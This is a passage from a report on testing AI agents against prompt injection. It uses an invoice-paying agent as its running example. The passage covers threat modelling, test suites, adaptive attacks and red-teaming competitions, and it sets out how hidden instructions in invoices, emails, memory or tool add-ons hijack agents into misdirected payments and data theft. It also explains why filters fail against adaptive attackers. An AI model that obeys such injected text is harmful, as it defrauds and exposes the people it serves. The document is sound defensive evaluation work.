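- **Spoofing:** a fraudster poses as a supplier.
- **Tampering:** hidden text changes the agent's instructions.
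- **Repudiation:** no record shows which invoice led to a payment, so nobody can prove who caused it.
- **Information disclosure:** the supplier list leaks.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of invoices stops the agent from working.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an outsider gets a payment drafted, which they have no right to do themselves.

Security engineers call the last case a "confused deputy", because a program with more authority than the attacker uses it on the attacker's behalf.

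Huang objects that STRIDE has no categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. OWASP also says that STRIDE needs extending and describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of it, though Huang was a core contributor to the OWASP guide that contains this assessment. The guide follows no particular method and advises practitioners to choose one that suits their organisation.

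Leath and Huang (2026) conclude in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic and take shape only as it runs. STRIDE works when an analyst can draw the boundaries in advance. But a single message may lead an agent to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the model chooses which ones to cross while reading text that an attacker may have written.

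This confuses the boundaries with the route an agent takes across them. The invoice agent may take a different route for each invoice, but it can use only the tools and permissions it has, and the team can list those beforehand. Leath and Huang's own evidence supports this. Their tool, TITO, reads an agent's source code without running the agent. In their example, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, and it traced an unguarded path from user input to shell commands. TITO could not have found that path if the boundary had existed only at run time.

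Zhang and colleagues offer firmer evidence that STRIDE remains useful. They applied it to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, at three boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent calls tools, and where it reaches the network. They used four of the six threat types, leaving out denial of service, which was hard to see without running the program, and repudiation, which concerned audit logs outside their study. They had to split tampering into two categories because hostile text can corrupt either the prompt or a tool's operation, and different code protects each.

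The researchers used these categories to write search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that look for flaws in source code. They tested the rules on 217 disclosed OpenClaw flaws that they had not used to write them. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8%, and CodeQL's rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The gain came from the agent-specific rules, and another method might have led to equally good ones. The rules also raised many false alarms on live code, and they do not address failures that depend on how the model interprets a text. Even so, the results suggest that the method behind the categories still works for agents, because it led the researchers to the right parts of the code.

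One STRIDE habit that needs to change is trusting everything inside a boundary. In a hospital example, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a system into eight trust zones and assumes that data moving within a zone is secure. But an invoice agent's memory might be in the same zone as its harness and still contain text written by a stranger. The diagram should therefore record where text came from as well as where it is now. Older threat models also separate the movement of data from the commands a program executes. For agents, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats the two as a single flow, so an arrow marked "invoice data" could also carry commands.

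Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store and an actor at once. In its example of an agent that books business travel, replacing the agent with ordinary software would barely change the threats if it only queries an internal database, so STRIDE is enough. If the agent also deals with outside airlines and approval systems, Bishop Fox recommends using MAESTRO as well.

Boundaries move when an agent can extend its own reach. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) examines agents that discover tools and write programs to call them, without a predefined set of permitted calls. An analyst cannot list every action such an agent might take, so has to draw the boundary around the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the code runs) and test whether it holds. An agent that inherits its user's permissions raises a similar problem, because it can do more for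 a finance director than for a clerk. The team should model the user with the most permissions. The invoice agent has fixed tools and its own login, so STRIDE is adequate at its boundaries, and the team can use MAESTRO to check for anything the diagram left out.

### Where the defences sit

The threat model also has to show which part of the system could stop each attack, because the company can change only some parts. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts current practices by where they operate.

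Developers train the model to prioritize security and teach it whose instructions take precedence. A company that rents its model can choose one with good results but cannot retrain it.

Guardrails and architecture are the defenses around the model. Some are fixed rules, such as sandboxes, limits on which files the agent can open, and restrictions on where it can send data. One design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so untrusted text can't quietly take over a command. Other defenses, such as classifiers that look for attacks in the agent's inputs and outputs, work only some of the time. The brief advises against relying on detection alone.

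The harness is a natural place for logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. It can also mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from other text, and block links that might carry private data out. Some developers keep directories of vetted tools and test any others in a sandbox before giving them real data.

The invoice company can do the most to defend itself in the architecture, the harness and the tools. If the payment tool accepted only the account on the supplier record, it would stop the attack in the first row of the table even if the invoice fooled the model. This rule would not help against a dishonest employee who changed the record. The company also relies on its accountant to approve payments, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create an illusion of oversight if people click through them.

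The brief also describes a quick check for what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three is at much greater risk of leaking data, and one proposal is to forbid the combination in high-risk uses. The invoice agent has the first two. It sends no email, but a released payment could carry a little information out in its reference field, which the payee can read. The check covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it can still draft a payment to a criminal.

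### How threat models go wrong

A tool missing from the diagram can invalidate the whole threat model. For example, during a trial, a developer might give the invoice agent a tool for replying to suppliers and never remove it. The agent could then easily send out private data by a route the diagram doesn't show. Comparing the diagram with the tool descriptions that the harness passes to the model will reveal the omission. Any logged call to a tool that isn't in the diagram will also reveal it.

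A threat model can misstate permissions if its author records what the agent should be able to do instead of what it can do. Lazer and colleagues caution that an application may not enforce the tool restrictions its framework supports, and that an agent's name or session number does not prove its identity. Bishop Fox's booking agent could write to the database of travel approvals, so an attacker might get the agent to approve its own purchases. A tester can look for such errors by logging in as the agent in a copy of the system and trying the forbidden actions. If the login can edit a supplier's bank details, a threat model that says the agent cannot do so is wrong, even if the system prompt forbids it.

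A supplier knows how the company likes its invoices and sees which ones it pays, and a former employee may remember the approval routine, yet some threat models assume an attacker who knows nothing. Testers can check how much a good result depends on secrecy by repeating the failed attacks, this time giving the attacker the system prompt and tool list. If many now succeed, the defence depended on the attacker not having this information. Adaptive attackers, who learn from each attempt, may not need to be given it.

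Finally, a threat model goes out of date if it isn't updated when the agent changes. Leath and Huang call this "threat model drift" and attribute it to routine changes, such as a new tool, an edited system prompt, a plugin, or a different memory system. They are promoting their own product, TITO, which can compare the threats before and after each code change and block the change if it introduces a serious one. But a scan of the code will miss a permission that someone widened in the payment system's settings. A simpler safeguard is to record in the threat model the exact versions and permissions it describes. If these no longer match the live system, the threat model is out of date.

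Even a correct threat model will contain threats that researchers have seldom tested. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies of attacks on agents that released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools in single-agent systems, and much less of it concerned interactions between agents and people. The invoice company can therefore expect to find published tests for the first row of its table, but it will probably have to write its own for the approval screen.

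## Choosing a test suite

The invoice company's threat model raised questions such as whether text in an invoice can change the account on a draft payment. Most teams will start with a published test suite to answer questions like these, so they need to know how the suites work and what their scores don't measure.

### Inside AgentDojo

Much of the later work builds on AgentDojo, the suite CAISI used in its hijacking experiments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a company chat on Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each is a small program that stores invented data and gives the agent tools to read and change it.

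As in CAISI's experiments, each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something, and the software fills them with instructions for the agent to carry out the injection task.

When the agent stops, two short programs check what happened. One reads the agent's answer and compares the workplace before and after the run to decide whether the agent completed the user's task. The other looks for the result the attacker wanted, such as a transfer to the wrong account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

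The software pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 cases in total. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence against injection, used version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases. The added cases are all in the office workplace, so an average over the newer version gives office tasks more weight and can't be compared directly with an average over an older version.

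AgentDojo measures the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. All three are necessary, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks, and the agent in the mango example completes both the user's task and the attacker's.

The original results are dated because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Even the best agents completed less than 66% of the user tasks when not under attack. More capable models were often easier to hijack, because weaker models tended to fail at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel attack that required two unrelated malicious actions never succeeded. The average attack success rate therefore depends heavily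 on which tasks the suite contains.

### What later researchers found wrong with it

Some of AgentDojo's tests were faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes injections that overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay. No agent could complete those tasks, however well it resisted the attack. Some checks were also too strict. In one task the agent had to send a colleague a summary, and the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that also sent another message failed. Repairing such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, with no change to the agent.

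A deeper problem is that the tasks are predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) reports that only six of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. To pay a bill, for example, the agent reads the file and sends the money. A defence can do well on such tasks by making the agent fix its plan before it reads anything and keep to it. The data the agent reads also contains few legitimate instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction it finds there. On real invoices, which are full of legitimate requests, the same defence could make the agent useless.

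AgentDyn tests this with a suite of the same name. Each of its 60 tasks requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL, the design that turns the user's request into restricted code, completed none of them, so its attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of security. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was much more usable, but its attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn.

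Some defences would probably work better in an office than these results suggest. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li, Wen and colleagues told them to finish without asking. The invoice company wants its agent to stop and ask about a changed bank account, so it should score that as correct behaviour.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also weak now. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five suites and found that all of them relied on template attacks, which use the same wording for every task. AgentDojo's creators expected this and designed the software so that others could add attacks. Projects such as AutoDojo and MetaPI address attackers who adapt.

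### AgentCanary's map of entries and impacts

AgentDojo tests only attacks that arrive through the data an agent reads. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a broader suite of 496 tasks, and classifies each by where the bad influence enters and what harm results. It covers five entry points and seven impacts, including leaked data, contaminated memory, loss of control over the system and unauthorised transactions.

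Separating entry from impact helps because one entry can lead to several kinds of harm, some of which other entries can also cause. The invoice company could choose the tasks in which outside content leads to a financial loss, then check separately whether a corrupted memory can cause the same loss. The table shows the average share of unsafe outcomes for each of the five entries across the 12 models tested.

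| Entry | What the agent faces | Tasks | Average unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | A user who asks for something harmful | 46 | 35% |
| Untrusted external content | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material | 181 | 9% |
| Persistent memory | A memory that already contains a malicious rule | 104 | 42% |
| Compromised skills and tools | An add-on with malicious code hidden in its scripts | 110 | 62% |
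| Intrinsic failures | An ambiguous or risky request, with no attacker | 55 | 41% |

The last row falls outside a security evaluation as this report defines it, because it involves no attacker. It makes up a fifth of each model's overall score, so a company that wants to measure attacks should leave it out of that score.

Each task runs in its own Docker container, an isolated environment that the software discards afterwards. In one example, the user asks the agent to find an email about holiday arrangements and summarise it. The email contains hidden instructions to read bank credentials from a file and email recent account statements to an outsider. Before the run, the software creates the email, the credentials file and a virtual bank account, so the agent can complete the theft. It then records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the network connections it makes. The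 mail server and bank are local stand-ins, but the commands run for real and memory carries over between the stages of a task. AgentDojo clears the agent's context after each task, so it cannot test attacks that take effect in a later task.

### Safety, vigilance and usability

Li, Wang and colleagues score agents from 0 to 100 on each of three measures. Outcome safety is whether the harm was prevented, security awareness is whether the agent recognised the attack and responded to it, and task utility is whether the agent finished the legitimate work. For attacks through outside content, memory and skills, outcome safety makes up 60% of the total score and the other two measures make up 20% each.

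Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 83.9, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus with 69.7 and GPT-5.4 with 68.5. GLM-4.7-Flash was last with 37.9. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders, so the ranking is less useful than the differences between the attacks.

Hidden instructions in outside content have received the most study but caused the fewest unsafe outcomes. Add-ons were much more dangerous, especially when their malicious code was hard to see. Qwen3.5-397B's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 13.7% to 76.5% when the code was moved from the description that the agent reads before using the add-on to scripts that the add-on runs. In separate tests, attacks spread over several sessions succeeded about half the time on average.

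The awareness score warrants more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 on outcome safety but below 25 on awareness when the attack came through outside content. The researchers call this "silent obedience" and expect such agents to fail against unfamiliar attacks. Their results only partly support this. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average awareness, about 53, yet 19% of its outcomes were unsafe, compared with 4% for Sonnet. An agent that ignores a planted instruction without comment may be doing what its owner wants. A release decision should give more weight to the outcome than to whether the agent remarked on the attack.

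The researchers also report that safer models were more useful, with a correlation of 0.94 between overall security and task utility. Some of that correlation arises because the overall security score includes utility.

A bigger concern is that Claude Opus 4.6 judged every run, including its own, and came first. Li, Wang and colleagues chose it after a small internal trial in which its judgments were the most stable and the closest to human judgments. Its lead may be genuine, but a second judge from another developer would make the result easier to trust. The judge also reads the full record of each run, including the planted text. AgentDojo uses fixed programs to avoid this risk.

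The suite can run the same tasks on different harnesses, and the results support testing the whole agent. Across eight models, the average scores on OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw were almost equal, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3, but individual models' scores varied a lot between harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 59.0 on OpenClaw to 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 rose from 62.3 to 71.7. Part of DeepSeek's fall came from Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which left more tasks unfinished, so a lower total does not always mean that more attacks succeeded.

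### Five other suites

The September 2026 survey by Baek and colleagues gives the sizes and settings of 11 test suites. Five of them cover most of what a company is likely to consider. The name of one includes MCP, which stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Suite | Size | Environment | Attacks covered | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (2024, history) | 1,054 cases | Prewritten tool results; 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools | Indirect prompt injection that harms the user or steals data | Attack success only |
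| Agent Security Bench (2025) | 400 attack tasks and 50 harmless ones | Ten scenarios with over 400 tools | Prompt injection, memory poisoning and backdoors in planning | Attack success and utility |
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark (2025) | 1.8 million attacks | 44 realistic deployment scenarios, 22 models | Prompt injection and policy violations | Attack success, policy violations, and whether attacks transfer between models |
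| MCP Security Bench (2026) | 2,000 attack instances | Ten domains with 405 tools | 12 types of attack on how agents choose tools, call them and handle the results | Attack success and task performance |
| AgentLAB (2026) | 644 cases | 28 environments with many-step interactions | Hijacked intent, chained tools, injected tasks, drifting goals and memory poisoning | Attack success and task outcome |

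The benchmark sizes are in different units. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark's 1.8 million entries are individual attacks on 22 models, whereas Agent Security Bench counts tasks. The success rates are also hard to compare because, as Baek and colleagues point out, "attack success" may mean that a model produced forbidden text, that an agent chose a malicious tool, or that something outside the agent changed. They recommend separating changed responses, changed goals or actions, and verified damage into three levels. If the invoice agent writes that it will use the new account, the attack has reached the first level. A draft payment to that account reaches at least the second level, and here it also reaches the third because the company's threat model counts a draft as damage.

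A test suite's definition of a successful attack can greatly change its results. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to those the agent had selected for each step, even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of the attacker's tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%. The utility score was also faulty, because a model could earn full marks by calling every available tool. The researchers advise against using this suite in future evaluations, and also against using InjecAgent, because it doesn't measure utility at all. They were promoting their own defence and corrected version of AgentDojo, but the faults they describe are specific, and anyone can check them in the public code.

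AgentLAB is the best match on the list for attacks that unfold over multiple exchanges. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents remained highly susceptible to these attacks and that defences designed for a single exchange did not reliably stop them. MCP Security Bench suits a company that gets tools from outside suppliers.

AgentThreatBench follows OWASP's list of security risks for agentic applications and runs in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A team that already classifies its findings by OWASP category can use the results without reclassifying them, and a team that already uses Inspect can run the benchmark alongside its other tests. But passing one test in a category doesn't establish that an agent resists everything the category covers.

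### What to weigh in choosing

Simulated tools are cheap, fast and easy to reset, so they suit a team that wants to compare ten models in a week or rerun its tests after each prompt change. However, in a simulation the agent can only cause effects that its developers thought of. Executable tools also reveal unplanned effects, such as a script that changes a setting while producing a harmless result, but someone has to build and isolate the environment. The invoice agent has a few fixed tools, so a good simulation of the supplier database and payment system would catch most of the effects that matter. A coding agent that can run any command needs to be tested with executable tools.

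A broad test suite helps a team find which kind of attack to worry about, but measuring how bad a particular weakness is takes many tests of that weakness. AgentCanary has 35 combinations of entry and impact but only 496 tasks, an average of 14 per combination, which is enough to notice a serious problem but not to measure a small one. It makes sense to start with a broad suite and then add tests where the agent did badly or where a failure would do the most harm.

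Public tests let a company compare its results with other people's, and outsiders can find mistakes in them, as they did with Agent Security Bench. But model developers can also train on them. Li, Wen and colleagues used somewhat older models for their main results because newer ones had probably been trained on AgentDojo's most popular attack template. A low success rate for that template may mean only that the model recognises it. A private set avoids this problem while it stays private, but nobody outside the company can check its quality. A company can use public tests to compare suppliers and keep a smaller private set for its release decision.

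Before the company has built anything, tests of a model alone can rule out weak candidates. After that, the AgentCanary results are a strong reason to test the whole agent, since a different harness changed one model's score by 15 points.

Generic tasks save work and allow comparisons, but they rarely include a company's own tools, rules and documents. Some suites now cover a single line of work. *NetInjectBench* (2026), for example, tests agents that manage computer networks, where an attacker might hide instructions in a log or support ticket. A company can write its own tasks if no such suite exists for its field.

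### Which threats have good tests

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats described in them into 32 families. The evidence from actual attacks is mostly about prompts, memory and tools. There was less coverage of attacks that persist across sessions, attacks on human oversight, and failures that spread through a whole organisation's systems. Of the 22 attack studies they examined closely, 16 tested single agents, as did 10 of the 11 test suites.

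*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different collection. Of 25 papers on benchmarks, 14 tested attacks through tool results and nine tested attacks through the user's request. Only one tested persistent memory, and none tested messages between agents. AgentLAB and AgentCanary have since added memory attacks, and a 2026 suite called TAMAS tests groups of agents, so those gaps are closing, but tests of human approval are still lacking.

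The methods are less mature than the number of suites suggests. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and few tested one against an attacker who adapts to it. Published materials often leave out the agent's starting memory, its permissions or the versions of its tools, so another team may get a different result. Baek and colleagues did not give the suites a maturity score, and they caution that their findings describe only the studies they selected. Ten of the 11 suites come from these 22 studies, so the figures for suites and the figures for studies are not independent evidence.

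### When the tasks do not match the threat model

A well-made suite can still give a company the wrong answer. The tool filter, a defence tested in AgentDojo, makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and blocks the rest. It cut attack success to 7.5% because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only require reading, such as summarising emails, while the attacker needs to send something. The filter could not help in the 17% of cases where the user's task required every tool the attacker needed.

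The invoice agent normally falls into that 17%, because its job is to draft payments and the attacker wants it to draft one. The filter would have to leave the payment tool available for every invoice, so a company that chose this defence for its 7.5% figure would get almost no protection against the first threat in its threat model.

The choice of model can go wrong in the same way. On one AgentCanary template that hides instructions in outside content, GPT-5.4 had no unsafe outcomes, while the rate was 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.2% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The order reversed on contaminated memory, where the rates were 38.5% for GPT-5.4, 35.6% for Sonnet and 26.0% for Qwen. A company that tested only outside content would pick GPT-5.4, a poor choice if an attacker's best route was through notes saved from earlier invoices.

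The remedy is to find a test for each row of the threat model. AgentDojo's banking tasks and AgentCanary's 39 financial tasks cover part of the first row, in which an emailed invoice changes the account on a draft. AgentCanary and AgentLAB have tests for memory, and MCP Security Bench has some for a tampered lookup tool. Tests for a dishonest employee who edits supplier records are harder to find in these suites. An altered record may contain only a false account number and no instruction, so a suite built around planted instructions would miss it.

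The company can copy AgentDojo's structure for the remaining rows. Twenty ordinary invoices paired with six attacker goals would give 120 cases, and a short program could compare the account on each draft with a list of correct accounts kept outside the supplier database. The faults in earlier suites suggest that the planted text should leave the real amount and supplier name intact, and that some invoices should contain genuine requests that the agent ought to follow or pass on to a person. The team can also test memory by processing a doctored invoice and then a clean one, without clearing the agent's notes in between.

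The attacker's goals should include the losses the company fears. Harmless goals, such as writing "mango" in the reference field, are convenient, but a suite made up only of them could overstate the danger, because an agent might follow a harmless instruction and refuse one involving a bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks seldom succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a security code. The team can test harmful goals safely in a copy of the payment system with invented accounts.

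The approval screen needs a test with people. Using the same test copy, the team could mix drafts containing wrong accounts into an accountant's normal work and count how many the accountant catches. None of the suites in the table includes such a test.

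## Testing against attackers who adapt

Suppose the invoice company writes 120 test cases in advance and its agent resists every one. A criminal whose first invoice fails can still reword it and send another, so the company also needs to know how the agent handles someone who keeps trying.

### Why fixed tests flatter defences

Developers often build a defence from examples of known attacks, so a good score on a public suite may show only that the defence recognises familiar wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with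 AgentDojo's standard attacks to 96% with tailored ones.

The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power and sometimes full knowledge of the defence, which a typical criminal would lack. But attacks on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, succeeded 76% of the time even without that knowledge, and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can't prove it is sound. A failed attack is therefore informative only if the tester tried hard to succeed.

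### CAISI's hijacking experiments

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, details the AgentDojo experiments on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding injection tasks for threats it had left out. In one of the new tasks, phishing, the agent had to email everyone the user was due to meet and include a link that an attacker could control.

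Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workplace and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81% of the time. Both figures are for the same model, so the increase came entirely from the new attacks.

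The red teamers had not written the new attacks for the travel, Slack and banking workplaces, but the attacks also worked there. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment. A criminal could therefore test versions of an attack on a similar agent and send the invoice company only the one that worked.

In a separate experiment, CAISI tested whether repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. The attacks were the same each time, so the increase came from variation in the model's responses.

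The 57% average also hid large differences between the tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker a foothold for many other attacks. It rarely completed the long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, but doing so even once would cause far more damage than sending a benign email to a stranger.

CAISI drew four lessons, none of which depends on the particular model. Researchers should keep improving shared test suites. Testers should adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, look at the results for each injection task as well as the average, and try attacks repeatedly wherever a real attacker could.

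### A competition with 464 attackers

A public competition can bring in many more attackers than a single red team. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one held in late 2025. Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools, designed it with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, and CAISI helped analyse the data. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

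The participants broke every model at least once and succeeded 8,648 times in all. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses how sharply the models differed and that the more capable ones were not always safer.

These rates are poor estimates of risk. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the organisers call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also include every practice attempt by people of all skill levels, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert would presumably do better than the average. Ten of the 13 models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some of them more vulnerable. Even a model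 with a low rate can be vulnerable in many scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

After the competition, the organisers tried a sample of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A team that wants a demanding fixed test should therefore collect attacks that beat the most robust models.

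Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds, the last in August 2026. By this autumn, the newest models had become much harder to beat with attacks from these rounds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, those figures come from rerunning attacks that people had already written, which is again a fixed test, however inventive the attacks were.

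### What happens to defences under adaptive attack

A company that can't run a competition can use software that revises its own attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added such an attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn and tested ten defences with five models. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and it had six rounds of revision for each target.

The filter PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from zero to 4.6%. A good score on the standard attacks could also have nothing to do with the defence. They succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to it would have looked excellent. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also reduced the agents' utility by between a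 quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, and ROPE, which checks whether sensitive values in a call came from the user, reduced utility by at most seven percentage points. ROPE comes from largely the same researchers as AutoDojo, so other researchers need to confirm its result.

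Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the user left more of the decision to outside text. Attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified everything and 54.2% of the time when the request left the choice of action to the text. The invoice agent falls between these cases because the company decides that the agent will draft a payment, but the invoice supplies the amount.

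*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences in more realistic settings. It turned three existing tests of what agents can do into injection tests, with 183 attacks and up to 12 rounds of revision. None of the defences kept both strong security and strong utility. The table shows the results for seven of them on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday consumer apps, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. It omits Meta SecAlign, which uses a different model.

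| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell instructions from data | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| DataSentinel | Looks for injections in the input | 41.7% | 77.1% |
| PromptArmor | Looks for injections in the input | 35.4% | 78.0% |
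| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 35.4% | 65.1% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into restricted code | 0.0% | 33.7% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of zero is partly due to the test, which had trouble delivering attacks to it. The other rates may overstate the damage, because an attack counted as successful once the agent requested the harmful tool call, even if the call never went through. The biggest gap is that the eight defences Wang and colleagues tested did not include Progent or ROPE, the two that combined security and utility best in AutoDojo, so it is unknown whether those two would hold up in the harder settings.

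On AppWorld, attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. Changing the account on an invoice payment is an attack of the first kind. The researchers also distinguish attacks from ordinary business by what the writer of a text has the right to decide. A supplier may state the amount due, so a higher figure on its own bill is not an injection, even if it is wrong. But a line claiming that the company has already approved the payment would be an injection, because a supplier can't grant that approval. The invoice company can use this rule when it writes attacker goals for its own tests.

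### Defences outside the model

Progent did well in another small test. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran it on three of AgentDojo's workplaces. An out-of-band defence sits outside the model and decides which of the model's requested actions go through. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced utility under standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, a much larger loss than in AutoDojo's tests without attacks.

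This is weak evidence by itself. The researchers used one small, older model and one design of adaptive attack, which may have been less persuasive to the agent than the standard attack. In one of the three workplaces, no attack succeeded even without the defence. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools on this principle. But AutoDojo's results point in the same direction, and there is a plausible reason for them. An attacker can beat a filter by finding wording that it misses, whereas beating a limit on actions requires reaching the goal through actions that the limit allows.

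To protect the invoice agent, such a limit would have to cover the account number as well as the choice of tool. AgentDojo's tool filter would not protect the agent because it restricts only the choice of tool.

### Fixed tests, software attackers and people

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Low enough to rerun after every change | High, because the attacks stay the same | Low, because real attackers revise their text |
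| Automated adaptive tests | Rises with the number of revisions and the price of the attacking model | Moderate, because the procedure stays the same but the attacks vary | Depends on how capable the attacking model is |
| Human red teams | Highest, because they take days or weeks of skilled work | Low, because people learn and teams change | High, especially for unfamiliar attacks and tricks aimed at staff |

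Automated attacks can be fast. *PIArena* (2026) reports an average of about eight seconds per case on question-answering tasks, though attempts that require an agent to work through a whole job will take longer. Testing with human attackers costs much more. The late-2025 competition awarded $40,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan (2025) paid out $171,800 in an earlier month-long contest on 22 models, which produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Neither sum includes staff or computing costs.

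People have also found attacks that software missed. In a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search had a 69% success rate on a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. Software attackers have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues used a team of AI agents to break models that had resisted nearly all the attacks from the competitions. They didn't give people the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether software has overtaken human experts.

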